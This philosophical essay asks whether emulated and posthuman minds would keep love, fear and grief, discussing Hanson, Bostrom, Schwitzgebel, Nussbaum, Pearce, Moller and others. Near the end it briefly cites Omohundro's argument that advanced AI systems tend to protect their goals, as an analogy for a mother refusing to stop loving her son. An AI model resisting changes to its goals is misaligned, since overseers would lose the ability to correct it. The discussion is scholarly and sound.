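Hanson expects emulated workers to remain recognisably human, even though he and Bostrom imagine them in much the same conditions. They earn barely enough to run, work perhaps twelve hours a day and compete more fiercely than people do now. His main reason is that engineers could copy brains long before they understood them. They could make a few tweaks, but could not usefully rearrange the whole brain. Features that support social life, and those we share with most mammals, would be lost last. A weaker interest in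 art, sex or parenting is more likely than the complete loss of any large human capacity.

Hanson thinks romantic pair-bonding would probably continue, and that many ems would also belong to teams that start and retire together and almost never break up. He expects ems to show off less than we do, partly because they would know each other better. He also expects them to read one another's minds within teams but disguise their expressions from outsiders, which is roughly what would happen if inspection were easy between colleagues but dangerous between strangers.

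His forecast leaves less room for fear and sadness. He expects employers to copy people who are agreeable, conscientious and "non-neurotic", meaning less prone to negative emotions such as anxiety and low mood. He also says that productive people are happier, which supports the hopeful side of Bostrom's guess about mood. But success at work can make people happy, so the correlation doesn't show that happiness makes them productive.

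The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and use pain and the threat of death to motivate them. He thinks fear worked well on Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit as free workers would. Caplan (2016) later predicted that most ems (emulated human minds) would be effectively slaves with little human personality. Fear would have a place in that future because employers would find it useful.

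Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that employers would select for productivity, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He had read dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none favoured robot-like workers or tortured slaves in modern jobs. This is better evidence than Caplan offers, but it comes from workplaces where people can resign and nobody can edit an employee's brain.

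Extrapolating from earlier eras, Hanson also estimates that the age of ems might last only a year or two. A typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years, because it runs a thousand times faster than a human. The limits on redesign that preserve human emotions in his account may not last beyond that period.

### Would anything still be difficult?

The philosopher Susan Schneider suggests in *Will Robots Wake Up?* that efficiency could also remove feeling by removing consciousness altogether. A learner driver has to concentrate on every detail, while an experienced driver can cover a familiar road with little awareness of driving. Similarly, a superintelligence that was already expert in everything would find nothing new, so it might never need the slow, focused attention that goes with consciousness in humans. Schneider presents this as a possibility and recommends that we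 wait and see.

In *Is Most of the Intelligence in the Universe Non-Conscious AI?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) replied that a superintelligence would not run out of hard problems, because there is no upper limit to the difficulty of mathematics or of outwitting another superintelligence. He added that a large mind needs to share information widely among its parts to act coherently, and many theories connect consciousness with such sharing. One reader who designs AI systems objected that the code for sharing information looks no more likely to produce experience than any other code. Schwitzgebel answered that he was offering information sharing as a sign of consciousness in a sophisticated system, not as proof.

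Schwitzgebel returned to the subject in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), which also responds to Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia*. In that book, Bostrom worries that people who could have anything they wanted would have nothing left to strive for. Schwitzgebel thinks competition would prevent this. Once one lineage of minds reproduces exponentially, everyone else has to compete with it for resources, which are finite even for a civilisation expanding at almost the speed of light. For example, someone who wants to turn a mountain into candy may have to compete for it with ten thousand other superintelligences.

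Schwitzgebel starts from the same endless competition as Bostrom but expects different traits to win. He doesn't expect the competition to be particularly hostile. Evolution often rewards cooperation, so it might favour minds that are loyal, benevolent and good company.

Schwitzgebel's argument against effortlessness is convincing, but a mind can work hard, and even consciously, without finding anything pleasant or painful. His argument about loyalty has the same gap as Frank's, because evolution favours loyal behaviour whether or not love produces it. Loyalty within a group can also be bad for everyone outside it. Pinker points out that ants, which are models of unselfishness towards their own colonies, also wage war and take slaves.

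### The assumptions that decide the matter

Much depends on whether the competition lasts. Another of Schwitzgebel's readers argued that the first superintelligence to get a few hours ahead would prevent any rival from arising. Schwitzgebel doubted that it could do this across space, because its distant parts could not coordinate and might split into competitors. If the reader is right, natural selection stops mattering, and feeling survives only if the winner has it or wants others to have it. The winner would be a singleton, but not necessarily one that did what Bostrom hopes.

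If competition does last, it can remove a feeling only where a variant without it does the same work using fewer resources. In the example of the upload that gave up music and friends, the takeover came entirely from a 1% advantage. An upload whose love is part of how its brain makes decisions and keeps promises may have no such advantage to gain from losing it. Engineers could create one if they understood minds well enough to separate love from those functions, and so could auditors if they made it easy to establish trust.

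Love therefore has its best chance of surviving among minds copied from humans, while those minds are hard to redesign and inspect. Both tasks will probably get easier as technology improves. After that, love would survive only if it turned out to be the most efficient way to make minds reliable, if it were protected in the way Bostrom describes, or if some minds valued it enough to accept a smaller share of the universe.

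## Could beings who are linked, copied and hard to harm still love, fear or grieve?

Even if competition left posthumans able to love, fear and grieve, they might have little reason to. A hiker fears a bear because it could kill her. If she had copies of herself in three star systems, she would have much less to lose, and if her companions had copies too, she would have less reason to fear for them.

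### Things beyond our control

In *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, Nussbaum builds her theory around her mother's death. She was lecturing in Dublin when she learned that her mother had a massive infection while recovering from a routine operation. On the flight home she swung between hope and fear, and was angry with the flight attendants for smiling. When she landed and phoned the hospital, a nurse told her that her mother had died twenty minutes earlier.

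Nussbaum argues that each of these emotions was a judgement about something she valued and did not control. To be afraid, she had to believe that something seriously bad might happen but was not yet certain, and that she could not prevent it. To grieve, she had to believe that someone of great value was gone for good. In both cases the value was connected with her own life. Many mothers are wonderful, but she was afraid for this one because she was her own, although she also loved her mother for her mother's own sake.

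A being would have nothing to fear or grieve over if it controlled everything it valued. The Stoic sage was supposed to reach that state by refusing to count anything fragile as good. A posthuman civilisation could instead try to reach it by making the people it values very hard to destroy.

A mind in a tough body could still feel fear. Nussbaum was in no particular danger on the plane, but she was afraid for somebody else. To be free of fear, a mind would also need everyone it loved, its projects and its friends' goodwill to be safe.

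Nussbaum goes further and says that grief is the judgement itself. She thinks a woman who says that someone she deeply loves is dead, and that she is not disturbed at all, has not really taken in the death. Nussbaum does not consider bodily changes essential. She would still have been grieving if her pulse had never gone above sixty, so on her account an upload without a heart could grieve too. Philosophy Talk's *Emotions, Judgments, and Mattering* objects that judging that someone has wronged you might cause anger without being anger. This objection does not defeat the argument about invulnerable beings, which requires only the weaker claim that the emotion depends on the judgement.

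Nussbaum argued in *The Therapy of Desire* that immortality would also change love. If children could survive without their parents, she thought, human relationships would become more optional and playful, like those of Homer's gods. Fischer (1999) replied in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* that people who could not die could still suffer pain, loneliness and separation. A child would still need protection from injury, and a failed marriage might even be worse for an immortal, since the unhappiness could go on indefinitely.

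Fischer is right that other things besides death are worth fearing, but his reply works only for immortals who can still be hurt. A civilisation that also cured loneliness and repaired every injury would be closer to Homer's gods and have less to fear.

### What a very intelligent mind could still fear

A mind intelligent enough to prevent a disaster no longer needs to fear it. At least on Nussbaum's definition, a mind also stops fearing a disaster once it learns that the disaster is certain, but it then feels something closer to grief. So a perfect forecaster might never be afraid, but it might mourn its friends years before they died.

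No real forecaster would be perfect, because uncertainty shrinks much more slowly than knowledge grows. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend useful forecasts by only about ten days. Distance also limits what even a very intelligent forecaster can know, because light from a star eleven light years away takes eleven years to arrive.

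Rivals are even harder to predict, because they can be unpredictable on purpose. Suppose an enemy will attack one of two settlements and the defenders can protect only one. If the enemy chooses with a truly random device, the defenders will guess right half the time, and more intelligence will not improve their odds. Such enemies may well exist, since even posthumans may have to compete for resources.

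Copies protect a mind well against separate accidents, but less well against enemies or faults that can affect every copy. Suppose a mind keeps three copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed by accident each year, and replaces any lost copy at the end of the year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that destroys all three, such as a war or a fault in their shared software, almost all the risk comes from that disaster. Extra copies with the same fault would not reduce it. Over a thousand years, the mind has about a 63% chance of dying.

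Copying also creates a danger that humans do not face. Someone who stole a copy could imprison or torment it for as long as the hardware lasted, while the original carried on unaware.

Posthumans would probably have fewer things to fear than we do, and they would fear enemies, thieves and shared faults more than falls and predators. According to Big Questions Online's *What Is the Role of Love in Human Freedom?*, caring about something partly means being afraid when it is threatened and relieved when the threat passes. If that is right, fear will make sense for posthumans as long as they care about anything they might lose.

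### A death with a backup

Mira is an upload who saves a complete backup of herself every Sunday at midnight. One Sunday evening, nearly a week after the last backup, a fire destroys the computer she runs on. On Monday her friends start the backup, and she wakes up thinking it is still the previous Sunday.

The restored Mira has the same character and skills, and she remembers all but about one ten-thousandth of her two centuries of life. During the time she has lost, she had forgiven her brother on Tuesday after a thirty-year quarrel, and on Thursday she had met a man called Tomas and fallen in love. Now she is still angry with her brother and has never heard of Tomas. Her brother can tell her about their reconciliation or play her a recording, but she would have to forgive him again, and she might not.

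Whether anyone died depends on what a person is. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a person's identity over time consists only in a chain of overlapping memories, beliefs, intentions and other mental states. The restored Mira continues the chain from the last backup, so on this view the fire harmed her roughly as much as a week of amnesia would have. *Love, Emotion and the Singularity* (Lunceford, 2018) quotes the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who holds the opposite view that only information can be copied and a self is not information. If Hauskeller is right, Mira died in the fire, someone new woke up with her memories, and her friends have as much reason to grieve as they would after any other death.

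On Parfit's view, the loss is a matter of degree. If Mira were restored from a fifty-year-old backup, she would lose a quarter of her life, and her friends might reasonably feel that much of the person they knew had gone. If she ran a thousand times faster than a human, a week would contain about nineteen years of experience, so weekly backups would be too infrequent.

Even on Parfit's view, Mira had something to fear as the fire spread, because nobody would carry on from the person she had become that week, at peace with her brother and in love with Tomas.

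An old friend of Mira's has lost a few conversations with her. Tomas has lost nearly everything he had with her, even though she is alive and well and might agree to spend time with him. Backups preserve less of a relationship the newer it is, so people in a civilisation that used them would have most reason to grieve over new relationships.

The same is true of the settlement that the stellar flare destroyed. Its inhabitants could have been sending backups home by radio, and the last backup would have arrived shortly before news of the flare. Most of the two million might then live again, but any children born since the last transmission would be gone completely.

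Backups would not stop people from losing relationships. A friend could still betray you, lose interest, or change gradually over ten thousand years until nothing you loved in them was left. You could start an old backup of that friend, but it would be a second person, and the one who had changed would be no closer to you. Very long lives would bring many more chances of this kind of loss than a human lifetime does.

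### What love requires

Whether love could survive these conditions depends on what it is. In a passage that The Philosophical Salon quotes, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt says love has less to do with how things make a person feel than with the fairly stable motives that shape their preferences and conduct. Quinn, in *The Reasons of Love*, a review of Frankfurt's 2004 book of that name, sets out four features that Frankfurt thinks all love must have:

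- The lover cares about the beloved's good for its own sake.
- Nothing else can take the beloved's place, however similar it is.
- The lover treats the beloved's interests as their own, and suffers when things go badly for the beloved.
- The lover cannot start or stop loving just by deciding to.

A mind could have all of these without a human body, and all except the suffering without any obvious need for feelings.

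Another philosopher, David Velleman, thinks love is a response to the value someone has as a person, especially their capacity to care about things. He thinks it is a mistake to define love by what the lover wants, because people can love a cranky grandfather whose company they cannot stand, or a friend they feel no urge to do anything for. In his view, seeing a person's value clearly means dropping one's emotional defences, which is why the people we love can hurt us so badly.

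These theories have different implications for a civilisation in which nobody needs much help. Frankfurt's lovers would still care about each other's good, but they would have less to do about it. Velleman's lovers would be almost unaffected, because love as he describes it doesn't depend on the beloved's needs. But it does seem to require that the lover have emotional defences to drop, and a mind that couldn't be hurt by contempt or indifference would have no use for such defences, even if it were easy to destroy.

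Copying can also make it unclear whom a person loves. Suppose Ana loves Ben, and Ben copies himself, so that there are now two Bens with the same memories of her. Frankfurt's rule against substitutes does not settle which one she loves, since they have an equal claim to be the man she knew.

Velleman's view gives her a better answer, though he developed it for ordinary people. He borrows Kant's distinction between things with a price, which an equivalent can replace, and persons, whose dignity rules out such exchanges. Each Ben is a person, so the survival of one does not make up for the death of the other. Ana might come to love both, or only one after the two had lived apart for a few years. Copying would then give her more people to love without making any of them replaceable.

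Velleman thinks we love only a few people partly because loving someone takes so much attention, and partly because we can see the person clearly in only some of those we meet. A posthuman with more attention and better perception might love thousands of people as fully as a human loves a handful. This is a reason to expect more love among greater minds, whether or not love is useful.

### Whether love needs a body

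Lunceford thinks both kinds of theory leave out too much, at least for romantic love. Human love involves hormones such as oxytocin, the brain's reward system and constant responses to another person's body. In one study of new couples he cites, each partner's hormone levels influenced their own behaviour and the other partner's hormones. He concludes that a purely digital machine could only imitate love, and that a superhuman intelligence capable of love would have to be partly biological.

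The evidence about how humans love does not show that nothing else could. An upload's designers could emulate hormones as well as neurons, and could give it a simulated body that blushes and trembles. Lunceford would presumably call the result another imitation, but he would then need an argument that biology itself matters, which he cannot get from studies of oxytocin.

The disagreement is also partly about which kind of love is meant. *The Amorality of Romantic Love* contrasts the passion of Romeo and Juliet, with its intrusive thoughts and violent desires, with the calmer companionate love that can last for decades. It names Frankfurt and Velleman among those who do not count the passionate kind as serious love. Lunceford's argument is most convincing about passion. Posthumans without bodies might well lose the racing heart of a new romance but keep companionate love.

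### If minds merge

Lunceford also quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that machines will be able to join together and separate at will. Kurzweil added that humans "call this falling in love" but do it unreliably. Lunceford replies that pooling resources, intelligence and memories sounds more like working for a corporation.

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by Danaher and Petersen, makes the fullest case for merging. It distinguishes two forms of hivemind. In the broad sense, a hivemind is a group whose members together form a further agent, as some couples and companies may already do. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the group, and nobody could recover them as separate individuals.

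Minds can also unite in different respects and to different degrees. They have "rational unity" when they share beliefs, goals and plans, and "phenomenological unity" when they share experiences. A well-run company has some rational unity, although its employees do not feel one another's headaches. If a grandmother could watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, the two would share that experience, but they might still have different beliefs and goals.

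Danaher and Petersen argue that merging could perfect intimacy. People in love want to get past the barriers between them, but at present they can't do so completely. Technology that let them share sensations and emotions would remove more of those barriers, and a full merger would remove the rest.

One objection to love between linked minds is that intimacy needs two people. Kant thought something similar about friendship, in which love "bids friends to draw closer" while respect requires them to keep a proper distance (quoted in Stern and Watts, *Love's Object, Love's Aim*). Danaher and Petersen reply to the objection that members of a looser hivemind could keep some sense of being separate, and that even if a merger ended separateness, nothing in the logic of intimacy requires lovers to stop short of merging.

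In a looser hivemind, shared thoughts could deepen love a great deal if, as Velleman thinks, love involves seeing another person clearly. Something might be lost, because a lover who could hide nothing would no longer be choosing to trust anyone. But people could avoid that by controlling what they shared.

The claim about full mergers is weaker, because even if it is good for people to become closer, it does not follow that merging completely is best. Danaher and Petersen quote the philosopher Paul Churchland's suggestion that people with linked brains would understand each other "intimately and efficiently", much as the two halves of a human brain do by exchanging huge amounts of information. Churchland is probably right, but this kind of understanding is not enough for love, since nobody thinks the left half of the brain loves the right half.

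Frankfurt's theory gives a less bleak result. He regards self-love as an especially pure form of love because the lover's interests and the beloved's are identical. If Ana and Ben merged, their love for each other could survive as the new mind's love for itself. This would be little comfort to anyone who thinks love has to be for someone else.

A merged mind could still love someone or something outside itself. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt says that almost anything can be an object of love, including a group, an ideal or a tradition. A hivemind might love another hivemind, or the humans it came from. It would have to absorb every other mind before it had no person to love except itself.

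Some philosophers doubt that individuals would disappear so easily. Christine Korsgaard argues that whatever shares a body has to act as one agent, because a body can carry out only one plan at a time. Tim Christie argues that our morality rests on the biological fact that humans are separate organisms, and that a collective with shared experiences would have a morality so different that we can hardly imagine it. Danaher and Petersen point out that both arguments depend on current technology, as Korsgaard and Christie accept.

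Korsgaard's argument may still help predict which minds would merge. A thousand minds flying one spaceship have to agree on a course, which pushes them to become a single agent for that purpose, but not to share tastes in music or love the same people. Efficient cooperation alone would therefore produce something like a crew of many separate people.

Danaher and Petersen compare merging with a group to voluntary euthanasia if the merger dissolves the individual, although they think parts of the person would live on in the group. They advise people to try moderate forms of merging first.

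### Twins who share a body or a brain

Conjoined twins are the closest existing thing to linked minds. Danaher and Petersen mention Chang and Eng Bunker, nineteenth-century brothers who were joined at the torso for life and had very different personalities. But their brains were separate, so they show only that two people can stay distinct while sharing a body.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 with joined heads, are a closer case. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay most sensory information to the rest of the brain. Relatives and journalists have described one twin reacting to food in the other's mouth, or to something only the other could see. These observations are mostly informal and cannot establish whether the twins share a single experience or have two similar ones. Relatives and journalists also describe the sisters as having different tastes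 and sometimes quarrelling. If these accounts are accurate, two people can share some sensations from birth and still be separate enough to love or annoy each other. The case provides little evidence about minds that shared everything.

### What each change threatens

| Change | Fear | Sadness | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prediction | Less fear of nature, but not much less of equals | Can begin before the loss | Hardly affected |
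| Backups | Less fear of accidents, more of theft and shared faults | Much less over old relationships, little less over new ones | Hardly affected |
| Copying a person | Depends on whether the copies share the same dangers | Each copy is still someone to lose | More people to love, but less clear whom one loved before |
| Shared thoughts | Spreads more easily | Spreads more easily, but so does comfort | Probably deeper |
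| Complete merger | All in one mind | Less over members, since none is separate | Ends between members |

Backups and foresight reduce fear and sadness by making people harder to lose. They have almost no effect on love, which needs another person but doesn't need that person to be fragile. Merging minds threatens love most, because it removes the other person, and it may do little for safety. A civilisation of a billion separate minds can survive one of them going mad, but if they all merged into one, a single bad idea could destroy the civilisation and leave nobody to grieve.

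## Would posthumans who could edit their feelings give up fear and sadness?

A civilisation that understood its own minds could change fear and sadness directly, so that dangers and deaths no longer caused distress. If its members could make such changes freely, and neither choice put them at a competitive disadvantage, would they still want to be able to feel afraid or sad?

### Pearce's gradients of well-being

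The British philosopher David Pearce predicts in his online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering in all sentient life, and that historians will be able to date the world's last unpleasant experience.

Pearce would keep emotional ups and downs but move the whole range upwards. He does not recommend constant, uniform bliss, like that of laboratory rats that press a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglect food and sleep. A creature that felt equally wonderful whatever it did would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Pearce and Raal, 2025), he puts the present human range at −10 to +10 and imagines one from +70 to +100. The worst moment of a posthuman's life would then be far better than the best moment of ours, but a drop from 100 to 70 could still warn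 that something had gone wrong.

Pearce sketches how this might work for physical pain. Nerves that signal an injury now connect to cells that produce pain. Engineers could instead connect them to cells that produce slightly less pleasure than neighbouring cells, and a baby would learn to avoid hot stoves by seeking the most pleasure.

### At the edge of a cliff

Suppose a walker can stay on a path, which is worth 5 on the human scale, or step out onto a crumbling cliff edge for the view, which is worth 6. At the edge she has a 1 in 10 chance of a fall that would injure her badly, at −10. To convert these values to Pearce's range, multiply each by 1.5 and add 85:

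| | Human range | Pearce's range |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on the path | 5 | 92.5 |
| Enjoying the view safely | 6 | 94 |
| Falling | −10 | 70 |
| Going to the edge, on average | 4.4 | 91.6 |

The path is better on both scales. Stretching and shifting a scale never changes which option has the highest average, so a mind that only calculated would make the same choices on either. Yudkowsky (2009) similarly points out in *Serious Stories* that adding a trillion to the value of every outcome leaves an agent with the same utility function.

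The example of a fatal fall strengthens Pearce's case. Death deprives people of all the moments they would otherwise have had, so someone whose days average +85 loses more by dying than someone whose days average +1. A blissful walker who understood this would have more reason than we do to keep away from the edge.

But fear also has to interrupt people, as well as help them rank options. The walker may be absorbed in the view when the rock starts to give way, and something has to stop her within a second. At +72 she would still feel better than any human ever has, so the dip might not stop her. Pearce's website, HedWeb (2026), compares life on his scale to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout. The comparison shows that a dip in pleasure can guide behaviour, but not that it can stop someone mid-step.

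Engineers might be able to make a feeling urgent without making it painful. One reader of *Serious Stories* suggested that the main trouble with pain is that it is "pushy" and impossible to tune out. Hearing your own name across a crowded room is also hard to ignore, but it doesn't hurt.

They would have to get the replacement right, though. People with pain asymbolia can tell where a pain is and how strong it is but don't mind it, so their motive to act on it is much weaker. People who feel no pain at all have to keep checking themselves for cuts and burns, and even Jo Cameron, whom Pearce often cites as a model, has burned herself without noticing. None of these people had a substitute signal, so their injuries don't refute Pearce, but they do show the danger of losing the old signal before a new one works.

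It is also unclear what zero means on these scales. If only the differences between states affect behaviour, it is hard to say why 70 would be pleasant rather than the old agony under a new label. Yudkowsky wonders whether removing the worst states would just make the worst remaining ones feel as bad. He guesses it wouldn't have to, because human brains have separate circuits for positive and negative feedback, and he has never heard of people without pain finding a shortage of pleasure unbearable.

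If he is right, zero is a real boundary, at least in brains like ours. But then the negative circuits may do something that the positive ones can't, and a mind without them might act differently after all. Pearce's proposal works only if living entirely above zero makes an enormous difference to how a life feels but hardly any to what a mind can do. He admits that unpleasantness could turn out to be indispensable for some kinds of judgement or self-examination.

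If engineers managed that, the walker would still have a functional fear. The drop in pleasure would signal that the cliff was dangerous, draw her attention to it and prompt her to return to the path. She would lose only the dread, and it is hard to see why she would miss it.

### The death of a child

Grief is a harder test, because there is usually nothing left to avoid or repair. Pearce argues that if a friend had a terrible accident, she would be unable to suffer, and you would work harder to restore her than any present human could, because the right kind of happiness increases motivation. That is a good answer for a friend who can recover, but it doesn't apply to a child who has died. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, an online discussion, he says he wants science to abolish ageing and bereavement as well, but some people might still die permanently because of wars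 or faulty backups.

Elsewhere on HedWeb, Pearce says he would want his own death to diminish his friends' well-being, but asks whether he could ever be entitled to want them to suffer. If grief worked this way, a couple whose daughter died might see their well-being fall from 95 to 70 for a year, the worst of their lives, but they would still be happier than any human has ever been at a wedding.

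A defender of Pearce could compare this to a school that only gives marks between 70 and 100. Everyone at the school knows that 70 is a fail, just as everyone in the civilisation would know that a parent at 70 had suffered a catastrophe. But marks get their meaning from convention, and pleasure doesn't seem to. The parents would believe that their daughter's death was terrible but feel nothing worse than slightly reduced delight.

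The possibility of removing grief troubles people who think it is the fitting response to a death. They hold that grief fits the loss of someone irreplaceable roughly as a true belief fits the facts, whether or not it helps the mourner. Nesse (2005), a psychiatrist who studies the evolution of emotions, asks readers to imagine a drug that safely prevents grief. If grief were merely useless pain, encouraging everyone to take the drug would be humane, but he expects that many people would find the resulting world inhuman.

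Pearce answers that happiness needs no more justification than the experience of redness, provided it harms nobody. He adds that if past horrors called for sorrow, that sorrow would be another thing to be sorry about, and the misery would never end. Neither reply is very strong. Redness isn't about anything, whereas the parents' feelings are about their daughter, and Pearce himself expects most posthuman happiness to be about particular things. Grief can also be a fitting response to a death without lasting for ever or calling for more grief.

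His question about his own friends is more persuasive. The parents' pain does not help their daughter, and if she loved them she would probably not have wanted them to feel it.

### Recovering too easily

Humans may already be closer to Pearce's parents than they like to think. *Love and Death* (Moller, 2007) reviews research showing that many bereaved spouses, sometimes most, grieve only briefly and soon function much as they did before. In one study, two months after the death was the only point at which they had significantly more symptoms of depression than a comparison group. Around 10% of bereaved spouses become markedly happier. Some people never recover, and the risk of dying rises sharply soon after a spouse's death, so Moller does not claim that these losses are trivial.

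He rejects the cynical explanation that people never loved their spouses much, because they made sacrifices for them and hated to see them hurt. People also adapt surprisingly well to losing other things they care about, such as the use of their legs. But he thinks resilience gives us two reasons for regret.

One reason to keep grief concerns the person who dies. Most of us think we are important to our partners, and part of being important is that our absence would make a large and lasting difference. A baseball team that plays just as well after a star leaves didn't need him as much as he thought. Similarly, if a widower is content again within months and soon remarries, somebody else could fill his wife's role in his life.

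The other concerns the survivor. Moller suggests that emotions work somewhat like sense organs for value. On this view, resilience is useful, but it keeps a man who knows that his wife is dead and no longer feels much about it from fully taking in what he has lost. Moller quotes Proust, who found the thought of losing people he loved even more painful when he imagined that one day he would not mind.

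Moller invents a species, the Super-resilient, to show that the worry is not just sentimental. They would risk their lives for their spouses, but if one drops dead in front of them, they shrug and see what is on television. Anyone who finds this disturbing, as most people do, already accepts that there is something regrettable about recovering too easily, even if humans recover at about the right speed. The Sub-resilient, at the other extreme, grieve as deeply after fifty years as after half an hour.

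An editable mind could put itself anywhere between the two. Moller's argument gives it a reason to avoid the Super-resilient end, but much less guidance about how resilient to be. Moller stresses that he is not calling resilience bad all things considered, and posthumans would have a strong reason to recover from grief. A mind that lost one friend every ten years and never got over any of them would, after ten thousand years, still be grieving for a thousand friends as intensely as it did at first.

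The blindness argument is also weaker for a mind with other ways to appreciate a loss. A widower's memories fade and his attention moves on, but a posthuman might remember every conversation with its dead friend perfectly and understand exactly how its life would have gone if the friend had lived. That would not be enough if emotions reveal something that no amount of remembering and reasoning could. Moller suggests that they do, but does not try to prove it.

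A lack of grief doesn't prove a lack of love either. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a philosophy blog, points out that Seneca, a Stoic who argued against grief, had many close friends and wrote to one of them with obvious affection. Moller would agree that such a person can love the living, but his complaint is about what happens to the dead.

### Would a life without sorrow be worth living?

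In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky notes that writing manuals teach that stories need pain and disaster, and that stories in which everything goes well are almost unreadable. He considers the argument that if nobody would want to read about a painless world, nobody would really want to live in one either.

He doesn't accept the argument as it stands, because good lives and good stories meet different standards. Few people feel that their lives are empty because nobody is trying to kill them. Perhaps a story needs only striving, which doesn't have to hurt. Or perhaps great stories are sad because it is much easier to cause a human intense pain than equally intense pleasure, so writing about happiness can't affect readers as strongly. That would be a defect in human readers that a posthuman could repair.

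Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is very probably right that abolishing suffering is feasible, but he is still drawn to an alternative he calls "the path of courage". It would remove the kinds of pain that wear people down and make minds harder to damage, but leave the pain of a burned finger or the end of a love affair. He favours it mainly out of caution, because he sees human nature as a balanced structure and does not know how many large pieces one can delete before it collapses into something simpler, such as a machine for maximising pleasure. But he admits that he may just be afraid of a very different world, and he ends undecided.

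Pearce attributes most resistance of this kind to status quo bias. He asks what we would do if we met an alien civilisation that had abolished suffering and now lived on gradients of bliss. He thinks hardly anyone would urge the aliens to bring suffering back. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that sorrow makes lives better. It is less effective against the claim that grief is a fitting response to death, because someone can believe that and still think it wrong to interfere with contented strangers. They might also be appalled to learn what the aliens feel when a child dies.

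Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do every necessary job better than people can, and people can reshape their own minds. Parents would not need to look after their children if machines did it better, and nobody would need to exercise if a drug had the same effect. Negative feelings would no longer have a practical use, because there would be no dangers for fear to protect people from and no failing projects for sadness to make them abandon.

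Bostrom defends the value of life there, starting with pleasure, which he thinks people too easily dismiss as trivial. He adds experiences with a rich texture, such as the appreciation of beauty, and activities that people do for their own sake. People there could also give themselves artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. Some purposes that aren't artificial might also survive, because they require a particular person to act. For example, a machine can't honour your grandmother on your behalf by keeping up her traditions.

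Mourning seems to be something people have to do themselves. A machine could tend your grandmother's grave perfectly, but it could not miss her for you. So solving the world's practical problems would remove most of the use of sadness but leave the case for grief about as strong as before. The case for fear is weaker than the case for grief. People might want some fear in a game or on a mountain climb, but they would be choosing it as entertainment.

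### Why a parent would refuse to stop loving

Someone offers a mother an edit that will end her love for her son and make her happier. She can predict that she won't regret it, since afterwards she will not care about him. She will almost certainly refuse, and her reasoning might go like this:

1. She has to judge the offer by what she cares about now.
2. What she cares about now includes her son's welfare.
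3. After the edit she would no longer protect him or make sacrifices for him, so he would probably be worse off.
4. Her later contentment doesn't make up for that, because her own contentment is not what she wants for him.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect their goals, because an agent can usually expect to get less of what it wants if it stops wanting it. The argument doesn't depend on the agent having feelings or being especially fond of its own character.

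Smuts replies to Moller in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*. He thinks the real trouble with getting over a death is that we stop caring about the person, not that we become blind to how much they mattered. Someone who still loves the dead person has reason to dislike that prospect, however pleasant it will be when it comes.

This reasoning gives a much stronger case for keeping love than for keeping fear. The mother wants her son to be safe, so if a calm alarm would protect him equally well, she can give up fear without giving up anything she cares about. If fear makes her clumsy in an emergency, her love gives her a reason to get rid of the fear.

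Sadness is somewhere in between. The mother's capacity for grief does nothing to keep her son alive, so concern for his welfare gives her no direct reason to retain that capacity. She might retain it anyway because she wants to be someone who would mourn him, or because she agrees with Frankfurt that a lover suffers when things go badly for the beloved. The reason to keep grief becomes stronger once somebody has died. Psyche's *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?* explains that a sensible designer would give a creature some grief, but not endless grief. But talk of resilience is beside the point for someone who is grieving, because they are concerned with the dead person and not with themselves.

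A mother mourning her son might therefore refuse a pill that made her stop caring about him but accept one that took away only the pain. The second pill would be Pearce's offer, and people who think the pain is part of caring will refuse both.

So posthumans who began with attachments like ours would probably give up most unpleasant fear, keep love, and disagree about grief. But the argument for keeping love has limits. It gives the mother a stronger reason to keep looking after her son than to keep feeling love for him. If she could become an unfeeling guardian who looked after him just as well, she would need a further reason to refuse, perhaps that he wants her to love him as well. People's values also conflict, and someone in love with a person who treats them cruelly may be very glad to lose that love.

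### Small edits, and edits for other people

A mind that would never agree to stop loving might still lose its love gradually. Suppose a mother makes a series of edits to her mind, each meant to improve it, and each weakens her love by 1%, too little to notice. After a hundred edits she has 37% of it left, and after three hundred, 5%. Each time she decides whether to continue, she cares a little less than she did the time before. She could protect herself by comparing every proposed version with the original instead of the latest, but she would need to keep a record of the original's standards and continue to respect them.

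Side effects make this more likely. In *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), Pearce says that a higher baseline of happiness need not change anyone's values or relationships. He then calls this the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences, and says that in practice the change will transform life beyond our imagination. A mother who accepted the edit because of the homely story would have good reason to feel misled, though she might no longer care.

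She also couldn't rely on the testimony of people who had already had the edit. Pearce predicts that nobody who has experienced this kind of bliss will want to go back. He may well be right, but they would be just as satisfied if the edit had destroyed their attachments without their noticing.

The argument does not apply to minds that do not exist yet, because they have no earlier attachments with which to resist. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects parents to choose genes for their children's mood and intelligence, so the outcome would depend on what parents want. He thinks even ambitious parents will avoid genes for low mood, because miserable children compete badly and are harder to bring up. He expects lovable, affectionate children to be popular for similar reasons. If so, love could remain common among designed children while sadness disappeared within a few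 generations. But he concedes that pushy parents may prefer a self-centred kind of happiness to an empathetic one.

Pearce insists that nobody should force happiness on an adult. But he also notes that a far more advanced mind might see us roughly as we see toddlers, whose refusal of medicine we sometimes overrule.

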